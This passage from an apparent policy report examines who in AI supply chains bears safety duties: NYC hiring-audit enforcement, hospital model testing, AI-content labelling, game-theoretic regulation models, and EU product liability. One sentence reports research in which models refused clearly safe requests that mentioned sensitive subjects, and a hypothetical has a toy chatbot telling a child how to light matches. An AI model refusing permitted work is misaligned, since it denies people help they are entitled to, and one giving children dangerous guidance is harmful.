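In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for much longer than the students could, spending hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but such software doesn't always rank people, so the number of companies that should have published an audit is unknown.

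The published audits were often incomplete. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, so an auditor can't assign them to a group. In the example above, suppose another 20 women applied without stating their sex and none of them advanced. The true rate for women would be 40 out of 120, or 33%, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools with acceptable published ratios could violate the four-fifths rule after accounting for such missing data.

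Old audits also disappeared because some employers and auditors posted each new report at the same web address as the last one. The city doesn't seem to keep a public collection, so an applicant who wants to know whether a tool has become fairer over time would have to find a copy that someone saved.

### How the city checked

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings.

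The department examined 32 companies' published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, though doing so might have helped it notice more. The 17 are not proven violations, but the gap is too wide for a few borderline cases to explain.

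It was hard to get a complaint to the department. When auditors called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place. Relying on complaints was already a poor fit for this law, because applicants who never receive a notice may not know that a tool rejected them. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to train staff, fix complaint routing and, where appropriate, interview companies and have them demonstrate their tools. A demonstration could help with the problem of scope, since an inspector who watches a recruiter work can see how much weight she gives the ranking.

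### Hospitals that test their own models

Many US hospitals use models to predict, for example, which patients are likely to deteriorate or return after discharge. A model that works well in one hospital may work badly in another with different patients or equipment, so each hospital has reason to test it on its own data. The hospital is usually better placed to do this than the company that sold the model.

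Nong and colleagues examined whether hospitals evaluate the predictive models they use in a 2025 *Health Affairs* study. About 65% of hospitals used such models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where Nong works. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy using local data, and 44% had done so for bias. The data came from a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, MedTech Dive reports.

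Those numbers may understate how much hospitals tested their models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) used the same survey in a US government report, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, and separated hospitals that tested all or most of their models from those that tested only some or a few. In 2023, 63% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, and another 17% had tested some or a few. The 61% figure is so close to 63% that it probably leaves out the hospitals that tested only some or a few.

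In 2024, the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models rose to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias, and 58% monitored or evaluated all or most of their models after putting them into use. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports almost identical figures, but it analyses the same survey, so it isn't independent confirmation.

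The averages hide large differences between hospitals. This table gives the share that tested or monitored all or most of their models in 2024:

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Uses the leading vendor's patient record software | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another vendor's software | 52% | 45% | 49% |
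| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |

The share of independent hospitals that tested their models for accuracy went from 44% in 2023 to 41% in 2024, while the share among hospitals in larger systems went from 66% to 76%. A system can employ one team to test a model for all its hospitals, but an independent hospital has to find the staff itself.

Nong and colleagues similarly found that local testing was more common among hospitals with higher profit margins and those in larger systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. It was also more common among hospitals that had developed their own models than among those that used one from their record software vendor. A hospital that built its model already has people who understand it, while one that bought its model may assume the vendor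 has tested it.

Only 51% of hospitals responded to the survey in 2024, though Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this. Hospitals also reported on their own testing, and a "yes" could mean anything from a careful study to a quick look at a chart. The person who knew most about each hospital's IT was supposed to answer, yet 15% didn't know whether anyone had tested the models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had tested them for bias. Only a few per cent said they tested nothing. So in many of the hospitals that couldn't report any testing, the problem may be that nobody keeps track of it.

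Hospitals have since rapidly adopted generative AI, which writes text such as notes and messages. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals in 2025. They found that 77% used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier, and 73% used it to draft notes from recordings of appointments. The study doesn't report how many hospitals tested these tools.

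Of the hospitals using generative AI, 85% had tools from outside developers other than their record software vendor, and only 29% had developed any themselves. If hospitals still test bought models less often than their own, many of these newer tools may have had little local testing. A written summary is also harder to test than a risk score, because someone has to read it and compare it with what the doctor and patient said.

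### Labels that get lost between companies

A social network that shows an AI-generated video usually didn't make it, but its role is similar to a deployer's when it relies on the developer's machine-readable mark. The network has to read the mark and show users a label. Before Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply to AI providers and deployers in August 2026, large networks had promised to do this voluntarily.

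The publication Indicator tested those promises in 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The networks correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best with images, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

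A second test in March 2026 used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every network except Instagram had improved since the first test. The results depended on the AI tool, the network and the device used to upload the file, so a different mix of files could have produced quite different percentages.

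The networks performed well when they could read the mark. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, so their labelling already worked for at least one developer's files.

Meta's files show how a label can fail even if the developer has marked the content. Meta didn't seem to attach Content Credentials, the industry's shared format for recording where a file came from, although it helps lead the group that promotes that format. Instead, it used a marker defined by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. The IPTC naturally wants networks to read its marker, but Meta could also have fixed the problem by adding Content Credentials, as could the other networks by reading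 the IPTC marker.

Some networks also read the data but choose not to show it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead work on the shared format, told Indicator that many platforms sometimes use the data only internally. In those cases the viewer doesn't see a label, even though the developer has done its part.

### Engineers who think harm is someone else's job

The studies so far measured what organisations did, but Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI about how they thought about responsibility. The participants worked at eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. Some were found through personal contacts and referrals, and all but one of the participants were men, so the study explains a way of thinking better than it shows how common that thinking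 is.

Most participants acknowledged that AI could do harm but usually thought somebody else in the supply chain should prevent it. A researcher who had developed a general method for improving models saw no particular risk in it beyond the ways people can abuse any machine learning. An engineer who built a demonstration translation system didn't think he needed to deal with bias, because "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". He also didn't take full responsibility for the software framework he had built on, because other people had written it.

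Engineers closer to the final product could see possible harms more clearly, but some were glad to keep their distance. One technical lead at a company serving defence clients said programme managers act as a buffer between him and the customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work.

Widder and Nafus think this attitude comes partly from modularity, dividing software into parts that people can build and use without knowing how the other parts work. Modularity makes large projects manageable but also encourages engineers to treat everything outside their own part as out of scope. Time and status matter too. One participant said he had no hours set aside for responsible AI, and several teams gave the ethics paperwork to contractors.

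Some engineers did act. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a face detector into a system that identifies people. Customers could still build such a system, but it would take more work. Another participant became uneasy about a client's plan to track garment workers after watching videos of people working from six in the morning until nine at night. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew. She might never have objected if she had not inspected the footage herself.

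These interviews are now more than four years old. Cen and colleagues still cite them in 2026 to support the point that modular work can dilute responsibility, but they add no new interviews. The hospital survey is some evidence that the finding doesn't apply to every deployer. In 2024, only 3% of hospitals using predictive models said that none of the people or committees listed in the survey were accountable for evaluating the models, and 74% named more than one. However, naming someone as accountable doesn't ensure that the evaluation gets done, and when four or five parties are accountable, each may leave the testing to the others.

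### Why some deployers do more than others

Cost explains part of the pattern in hospitals, since richer hospitals and those in larger systems test more. It is a less convincing explanation for the social networks, because Google and Meta can easily afford to read a file's hidden data. It also can't explain why an employer would pay for a bias audit and then keep it private.

Missing information, which Reed and colleagues emphasise, is a more general problem. In New York, neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's software and training data. But some tests need much less help from the vendor, so its secrecy can't fully explain why a deployer would skip them. For example, a hospital can compare a model's predictions with what happened to its own patients, and a retailer can count how many men and women its tool rejects if applicants have stated their sex.

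Employer discretion and weak inspection probably explain more of what happened in New York, and each makes the other worse. An employer that wrongly decides the law doesn't apply to it faces a penalty of up to $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 over a year for one continuing violation. But a department that found one problem in 32 companies was unlikely to impose that penalty. Publishing a bad result would immediately give applicants evidence for a lawsuit, so a cautious lawyer might well advise the employer not to publish.

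Wright and colleagues would make the law depend on what a tool does. Any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking would need an audit, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. They also want employers to file their audits in a consistent format in one public collection. If employers or vendors also had to disclose who uses these tools, inspectors could compare that list with the audits on file.

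Hospitals may also have a stronger motive than retailers to carry out their duties. If a model misses a patient who is getting worse, the hospital's own doctors have to deal with the consequences, and the family may sue. A retailer that rejects a good applicant usually doesn't find out about the mistake.

### When a supplier stops leaving a safeguard to its customers

In cloud computing, by comparison, Microsoft has moved a safeguard in the opposite direction. Multi-factor login asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, so a stolen password isn't enough to get in. Microsoft long left it to the organisations using its cloud services to turn this on. In October 2019 it began turning it on by default for new customers, as part of a package of basic security settings that they could still switch off. In 2024 it started making multi-factor login compulsory for people who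 sign in to manage its Azure cloud.

In 2022 Microsoft reported that more than 30 million organisations were using the default settings, and that attackers compromised them 80% less often than its customers overall. Microsoft made this comparison itself and didn't run an experiment. New customers may differ from old ones in size or in how attractive they are to attackers, and the default settings included other protections. Customers could also still opt out at the time, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of compulsion. Still, a difference that large suggests the supplier's default protected many organisations that wouldn't have turned the feature on themselves.

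Microsoft could do this because it runs the login page, and the same login check works for different kinds of business. The small firm has similar control over some parts of its hiring tool. It could run a bias report every month unless the retailer turns it off, or refuse to rank anyone until the retailer uploads a current audit. But it can't make the recruiter think carefully about each application. A firm that blocks customers might also lose them to a competitor that doesn't, though this is less of a worry for a company of Microsoft's size.

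## Can moving a duty downstream make the product less safe?

If the law makes only a small firm responsible for the safety of its hiring tool, the developer of the underlying model may do less safety work and leave the rest to the firm. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026), the researcher Benjamin Laufer compares this to a rule that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duties on their large suppliers. The suppliers could relax their quality control because the restaurants have to inspect the food anyway. Diners are safer only if the restaurants add more checking than the suppliers drop.

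### A game with two firms

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this problem with a mathematical game. A "generalist", such as the model developer, builds its technology to a safety level b₀. A "specialist", such as the small firm, then raises it to b₁ and sells the product. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r × b₁. The generalist receives a share d of the revenue and the specialist receives the rest. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Their payoffs are:

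Generalist: d × r × b₁ − c₀ × b₀²

Specialist: (1 − d) × r × b₁ − c₁ × (b₁ − b₀)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety work is for each firm. Before the firms choose, a regulator can set a minimum for b₀, b₁ or both. Either firm can walk away, in which case both get nothing.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. Adding an amount x of safety brings the specialist 0.5x in revenue and costs it x², so its best choice is 0.25. The generalist knows that the specialist will add 0.25 however much the generalist adds. It faces the same trade-off, so it also adds 0.25. Total safety is 0.5, and each firm earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

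Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.4, which is below the 0.5 it already reaches. The generalist can now contribute no safety work, because the specialist must reach 0.4 even if it has to do all the work itself. The specialist earns only 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.4² = 0.04, which is still better than walking away. The generalist earns 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, slightly more than before. The rule was meant to protect safety but has lowered it from 0.5 to 0.4.

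The same formulas give the results for other minimums:

| Minimum | Generalist builds to | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the generalist | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

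A strict minimum for the specialist alone makes the product safer, but the generalist contributes just enough to keep the specialist from leaving and takes all the profit. Laufer and colleagues found that a minimum for the generalist alone never backfires, though here it reduces the generalist's payoff by a third. With well-chosen minimums for both, the product is twice as safe as without regulation and both firms earn more.

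The firms need a law to reach an outcome they both prefer because, without one, the generalist can't rely on the specialist to keep its word. Suppose the specialist promises to reach 1 if the generalist builds to 0.5. Once the generalist has done so, the specialist earns more by stopping at 0.75 (0.3125 instead of 0.25), which leaves the generalist with 0.125. The generalist can foresee this, so it doesn't build to 0.5. Regulating both firms makes the promise reliable, which could be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

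### How far does the result apply?

Laufer and colleagues proved that this result holds more generally. With costs of this form, as long as both firms get some of the revenue, there is always a minimum below the unregulated level that reduces safety when it applies only to the specialist. If the minimum is just below 0.5, for example, the generalist loses almost no revenue by letting safety fall to that minimum, but it saves a substantial cost because the specialist takes over much of its work.

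The generalist's share of revenue affects how many minimums backfire. With all the constants at 1, minimums between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire if the generalist gets 20% of the revenue. The range starts at 0.375 if it gets half and at about 0.30 if it gets 80%. Some minimums still backfire if the firms negotiate the split after they learn of the rule. Laufer and colleagues computed 49,686 versions of the game with different minimums and splits, and this happened under all three bargaining methods they tried.

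A later version of the paper lets the firms invest in performance as well as safety. Backfiring still occurs in every game where costs are quadratic and each firm would invest in both performance and safety without regulation. If the market rewarded only performance, the level of safety without regulation would be zero, so a minimum safety requirement couldn't lower it.

The theorem applies only to minimums below the safety level the firms would reach anyway, and a minimum at or above that level can't backfire. The game also reduces safety to a single number, so the specialist can replace whatever the generalist leaves out. In reality, the small firm can't retrain the developer's model, and better instructions may not make up for bad training.

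The game also assumes perfect compliance. Suppose the specialist might ignore the minimum of 0.4 and add its usual 0.25. The generalist would then gain by cutting back only if it thought the chance of compliance was above 80%. Given how few New York employers posted bias audits, a developer might doubt that its customers would comply that often. But if it wrongly counted on their compliance and added nothing, safety would fall to 0.25, half the unregulated level.

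For bias in hiring, the AI Act comes close to regulating only the specialist, here the small firm, because such bias is probably not a systemic risk that the developer has to reduce. The small firm will have to reduce risks as far as is technically feasible. That standard is strict as written, so the firm paying for nearly all the safety work is a likelier problem than the product becoming less safe. The standard would be weak in practice, however, if authorities accepted much less.

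Backfiring also requires a market that rewards safety. Rejected applicants aren't the small firm's customers, so the firm may earn little from treating them fairly. Without regulation, protection against bias could then be so low that almost any required minimum would exceed it. The danger is greater for faults that customers notice and dislike, such as misreading CVs, because the developer already works voluntarily to prevent them and could cut back.

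### A rival model in which nothing backfires

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different result. In its game, one model provider serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then add their own safety work and compete for customers.

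In this game, requiring a minimum safety investment from the downstream firms never reduces the provider's investment. If the firms would otherwise have invested less than the minimum, they invest more; if not, nothing changes. Requiring a minimum from the provider also never lowers total safety investment, though a very strict rule might drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier game's simpler costs and to the fact that it doesn't model competition and bargaining directly. When the firms agree on payment probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the firms fix their shares before the generalist starts work. Once the specialist has to reach 0.4 regardless, early safety work by the generalist brings in no extra revenue. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after doing the work, and the travel agencies will pay more for a safer model because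 it saves them money.

It's hard to know which assumption is more realistic. Small customers often buy on standard terms, so they can't easily offer a developer more money for extra safety work. But a developer could charge everyone a higher price for a safer model. Neither paper tests its game against data on what firms spend.

Even when moving a duty downstream doesn't backfire, Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little in safety. Every agency benefits from a safer chatbot, and together they might pay for one, but each negotiates separately and the provider captures only part of the benefit. He suggests a subsidy could help. His game assumes perfect enforcement and covers everyday errors, such as unqualified legal advice, not catastrophes.

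### When two checks are worse than one

Safety can also fall without any strategic calculation, because each party thinks the other is checking for errors. Suppose the small firm and the retailer both look for qualified applicants whom the tool wrongly rejected, and each check misses 10% of these errors. If the two checks are independent, both miss the same error only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, or for ten out of 1,000 wrongly rejected applicants.

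Now suppose each firm relies on the other and checks only half the cases, chosen at random. Each then misses all the errors in the half it skips and 10% in the half it checks:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

Together, the two firms miss about 30% (0.55 × 0.55). A single firm that always did its check would miss only 10%. Two firms would do better than that only if each checked at least 76% of the cases.

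| How the two firms behave | Errors missed |
|---|---|
| Both check every case | 1% |
| One checks every case, the other none | 10% |
| They divide the cases so that one of them checks each case | 10% |
| Each checks a random half | 30% |
| Both skip the same half, such as applications from busy weeks | 50.5% |

The last four rows involve the same number of checks and differ only in how well the firms coordinate. A law that gives both firms the same duty could therefore create a lot of work and still leave many errors in place.

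Researchers have studied similar problems with physical security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the facilities less secure. He gave three main reasons, which the designer Don Norman also discusses in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004):

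- **Common-mode error:** one fault defeats several layers of protection. If the small firm and the retailer use the same flawed test data, their checks may miss the same applicants, and the second check adds nothing.
- **Social shirking:** people do less because they expect others to do the job, as in the arithmetic above.
- **Overcompensation:** people take more risks because they feel protected. The retailer might let the tool reject applicants automatically because it knows that the small firm also checks for errors.

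Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simplified security system with a growing number of guards in *How a System Backfires*. The results supported two of Sagan's three explanations, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible but not how often it occurs, and a hiring tool is very different from a nuclear facility. Still, a second check is worth having if both firms actually do their checks and use different methods. Otherwise, it would be safer to make one firm responsible for the check and have the other regularly confirm that it was done.

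### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Choosing that one firm is harder. A common answer in law and economics is to choose the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply and effectively. Suppose a language model often misreads foreign university degrees, and the developer could fix this for €200,000. If 500 downstream firms each had to spend €2,000 on their own fix, the total would be €1 million, and some of the fixes would probably be worse. The developer should therefore fix it.

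But people often disagree about who the least-cost avoider is. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the example of a user who relies on plausible but false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more careful, the firm deploying it could have added warnings, a platform could have labelled the content, and the user could have checked it. Each precaution has a cost, and the cheapest may not be the most effective.

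The answer also depends on the type of harm. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that developers and deployers may be best placed to prevent unpredictable errors, such as invented facts, while responsibility for deliberate misuse may belong with the user. For material that is harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse images, they suggest everyone in the production chain may need a reason to prevent it.

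Looking for a single best party can also be a mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economist Steven Shavell's work on accidents to AI supply chains. If several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that bears none of its cost is likely to do too little. Fixing the misread degrees might take both a better model from the developer and a recruiter who looks at unusual qualifications. Making the developer solely responsible would give the retailer little reason to pay for the recruiter's time.

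### Arguments for placing duties downstream

Firms close to the final use know things the developer can't. A two-year gap in a CV may matter for an airline pilot, whose skills need regular practice, but hardly at all for a shop assistant, so the developer can't write one rule that suits both jobs. Similarly, detailed knowledge of viruses can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon, and it may be impossible to tell which without knowing who is asking and why.

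Downstream duties can also be more proportionate, because a duty that applies only to hiring tools doesn't affect other uses. If the law required every general-purpose model to be safe enough for hiring, a firm that used one to summarise football results would help pay for protection it didn't need. Strict rules for developers can make models less useful too. Curl and Rozenshtein cite research in which models refused clearly safe requests because the requests mentioned a sensitive subject.

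Another argument concerns open research. A university that publishes a model for free can't supervise everyone who downloads it and has no sales revenue to pay for compliance. If it were responsible for every later use, it might stop publishing models, and outside researchers would have fewer to study. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) proposes that responsibility for an open model should fall first on the deployer that adapts it for a particular purpose. This works if the deployer is an identifiable retailer with a reputation to protect, but much less well if the person who adapts the model is anonymous or wants to cause harm.

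Curl and Rozenshtein share Brown's concern that downstream firms may lack the means to carry out their duties. They add that some may lack the motivation, and that monitoring individual uses can be difficult at scale.

### Arguments for placing duties upstream

The developer controls the model. Laufer gives the example of a company that builds software to summarise doctors' notes. The company can test the summaries and have doctors review them, but it can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the underlying model, and it would often need the developer to fix any it found. The EU's rules reflect this to some extent, since under the one-third threshold most firms that fine-tune a model don't take on the duties of a model provider.

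Developers usually also have more expertise. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites several studies that found developers tend to be the least-cost avoiders. The operator can do less to prevent harm as a system becomes more autonomous, or as the gap between the developer's and the operator's knowledge widens. An agent that books interviews by itself gives a recruiter fewer chances to catch an error than a tool that only suggests candidates. This argument has become stronger as firms have moved from chatbots to agents.

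Scale is probably the best argument for upstream duties. A safeguard in the model can protect the customers of hundreds of firms, including firms that are careless. A regulator can also inspect a few large developers more easily than thousands of employers. That makes punishment more certain, and Curl and Rozenshtein point out that certainty deters people far more than severity does. A developer that expects a modest fine may therefore change its behaviour more than a retailer that faces a huge fine but never expects to receive it.

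But scale also spreads mistakes, so if a developer trains its model to treat career breaks as a warning sign, every hiring tool built on that model may do the same. Rules that apply only to established developers could also push customers towards less scrupulous ones if new developers can enter the market easily. And a developer that can't see how its customers use the model may block too much, which raises the problem of proportionality again.

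### Dividing duties by what each party can do

Reed and colleagues propose sharing responsibility along the supply chain based on contribution, knowledge, control and preventive capacity. Microsoft, itself an AI supplier, funded the project behind the paper, although the proposal would give suppliers more responsibility.

Suppose the hiring tool ranks parents lower because it penalises career breaks. The developer's model tends to treat gaps in a CV as a weakness, the small firm's instructions favour "continuous experience", and the retailer rejects everyone below a certain score. The four criteria might apply like this:

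| Criterion | Model developer | Small firm | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Trained the model that dislikes gaps | Wrote instructions that made this worse | Set the cut-off |
| Knowledge | May have seen the tendency in its tests | Knows its instructions and the ranking rules | Can see who was rejected |
| Control | Can retrain the model | Can change the instructions | Can change the cut-off or stop using the tool |
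| Preventive capacity | Could warn all its customers | Could fix most of the problem in an afternoon | Could review low-ranked applicants with career breaks |

In this case, the small firm should probably change its instructions first. The developer should tell its customers about the tendency, and the retailer should check whether the change worked. Each duty falls to the firm that can do it most easily. If the small firm had never mentioned experience in its instructions, the developer would be more responsible.

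Colorado's new law takes a similar approach to cases that reach court. In certain discrimination claims involving automated decisions, it divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026).

Flexible criteria are fairer than a rule that always blames the same party, but they are harder to follow in advance. The developer might think the small firm has more control, while the small firm thinks the developer has more knowledge. If each then leaves the testing to the other, they will again miss 30% or more of the errors. Regulators could reduce this risk by applying the criteria before a product goes on sale and naming one party for each check. They would also need to require the other parties to provide the information and access each check depends on.

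## Who is liable when a reassigned safeguard fails?

Criteria like those of Reed and colleagues can help firms agree in advance who runs each check. If nobody runs a check and someone gets hurt, a court may have to decide who pays. Liability is the legal duty to compensate the victim, and victims can start legal enforcement themselves by claiming compensation.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) contains the EU's main new rules on this liability and replaces a product liability law from 1985. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text used 9 December, which left products launched on that day under neither law. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

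### Which firms can a victim sue?

Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a manufacturer must pay for damage caused by a defect in its product, even if the manufacturer was careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software is a product whether the customer installs it or uses it online. The directive's recitals, which are explanatory notes at the start, expressly include AI systems and treat their providers, as defined in the AI Act, as manufacturers.

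Suppose the ward alarm in Schnurr's hospital example fails to alert a nurse, and a patient suffers a brain injury. If the alarm was defective, she could sue:

- the alarm's vendor, which also answers for defective components it built in;
- the maker of a defective component, such as the developer of an AI model inside the alarm;
- a firm that substantially modified the alarm outside the vendor's control and then supplied it or put it into service;
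- the importer or authorised representative, if the manufacturer is outside the EU.

The hospital only uses the alarm, so it isn't on this list, though the patient may have a negligence claim against it under national law. Under Article 13, an act or omission by a third party such as the hospital doesn't reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim. If the vendor's manual told nurses to check every patient hourly and they didn't, the vendor would still owe the patient full compensation.

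The manual matters when a court decides whether the alarm was defective. But according to the recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a vendor can't escape liability for a bad design by assigning the remaining risk to its customers.

The directive makes the modifier an additional possible defendant, whereas under Article 25 of the AI Act the modifier replaces the first provider. The modifier escapes liability if it proves that the defect lies in a part its modification didn't affect. The original manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose later and outside its control. Product safety law determines whether a change is substantial, so the uncertainty over changed settings and retraining also affects liability.

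Model developers have their own defence, because the maker of a component isn't liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or the instructions its manufacturer gave. A developer could argue that its model worked normally and that the vendor's system prompt made it ignore early symptoms. That argument is fair if it's true, but it could be hard to prove when several firms have each added a prompt.

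Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

### Who bears the cost in the end?

If several firms are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. Suppose the patient's losses are €600,000, and a court would assign 20% of the responsibility to the alarm's vendor and 80% to the model developer. She could collect all €600,000 from the vendor. The vendor could then try to recover €480,000 from the developer (called recourse) under national law. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the vendor, not the patient, bears that loss.

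Article 15 prevents firms from using contracts to limit or exclude their liability to an injured person. The indemnities and damage caps common in AI companies' terms can still move costs between firms, but they can't reduce the patient's claim.

A special rule lets a manufacturer that builds in a small company's software agree not to seek recourse from that company if the software is defective. Lawmakers wanted to help small suppliers innovate without the risk of a ruinous claim from a customer. In AI supply chains, however, the supplier is often a very large developer and the customer is the small firm. The directive doesn't expressly stop a large developer from demanding the same waiver, so whether that waiver is valid would depend on national law. A small vendor that signed one could have to pay for a defect in a model it had no way to fix.

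Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that the German and Slovak draft laws left out the rule for small suppliers. The German government considered the rule unnecessary because existing contract law already allows such waivers.

### What a rejected applicant can't claim

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not most of what could go wrong with the hiring tool.

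| What happens | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks women lower, and an applicant misses out on a job | No | Discrimination and purely financial loss don't create a claim by themselves |
| The tool leaks applicants' CVs | No | Data protection law covers privacy breaches |
| The retailer hires the wrong people and loses money | No | Only natural persons can claim, and the loss is purely financial |
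| The tool's phone app deletes an applicant's family photos | Yes, if it costs money to restore them | The photos are private data |
| The app deletes her work portfolio | Probably not | The directive excludes data used for professional purposes |
| An applicant becomes clinically depressed after the tool malfunctions | Possibly | Medically recognised psychological harm counts, but she must connect it to a safety defect |

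An applicant who suffers discrimination would have to rely on equality law or data protection law, both of which remain in force. The new rules therefore do almost nothing to support the bias check in the hiring example, even though it's the kind of safeguard that firms pass to one another.

PocketOS couldn't have used the directive either, because it is a company and lost business data. Similarly, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a firm that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. ActuIA contrasts this with JPMorgan, which leaves an agent's losses with the customer.

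The chatbot toys are a better fit. If a child in the EU suffered burns after a newly sold teddy bear explained how to light matches, the family could sue the toy maker and perhaps the model developer. Foreseeable use includes the predictable behaviour of children. The companies might reply that the bear only gave information, which the recitals exclude from the definition of a product. But the recitals also count AI systems as products, so the courts will probably have to decide how to distinguish information from an AI system.

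### Proving that an AI system was defective

The victim must normally prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. This is difficult if the evidence is inside a company's AI system, so the directive lets courts order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claim looks plausible. A court must presume a defect if the defendant refuses to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

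A further presumption can help victims in AI cases. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can still rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules could make the AI Act's duties more effective. A provider that failed to build in legally required logging, for example, would face a presumption that its product was defective. But the Act's high-risk rules can't have this effect until they start to apply.

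The duty to disclose covers only evidence the defendant has, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A patient who sues only the alarm's vendor may therefore not get the model developer's test results. She has good reason to sue both companies, but first she has to find out which model the alarm uses.

### How many countries are ready?

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished by late summer: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no known progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany published its law on 27 October. At least four states had therefore finished by early December, and others have probably passed laws since the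 summer. As of 4 December, Austria had held a consultation but had no government bill.

The delay affects victims directly because a directive can't by itself impose duties on private companies. In a country that hasn't passed a new law, the patient would have to rely on the old one, which national courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. It was disputed whether the old law even covered software.

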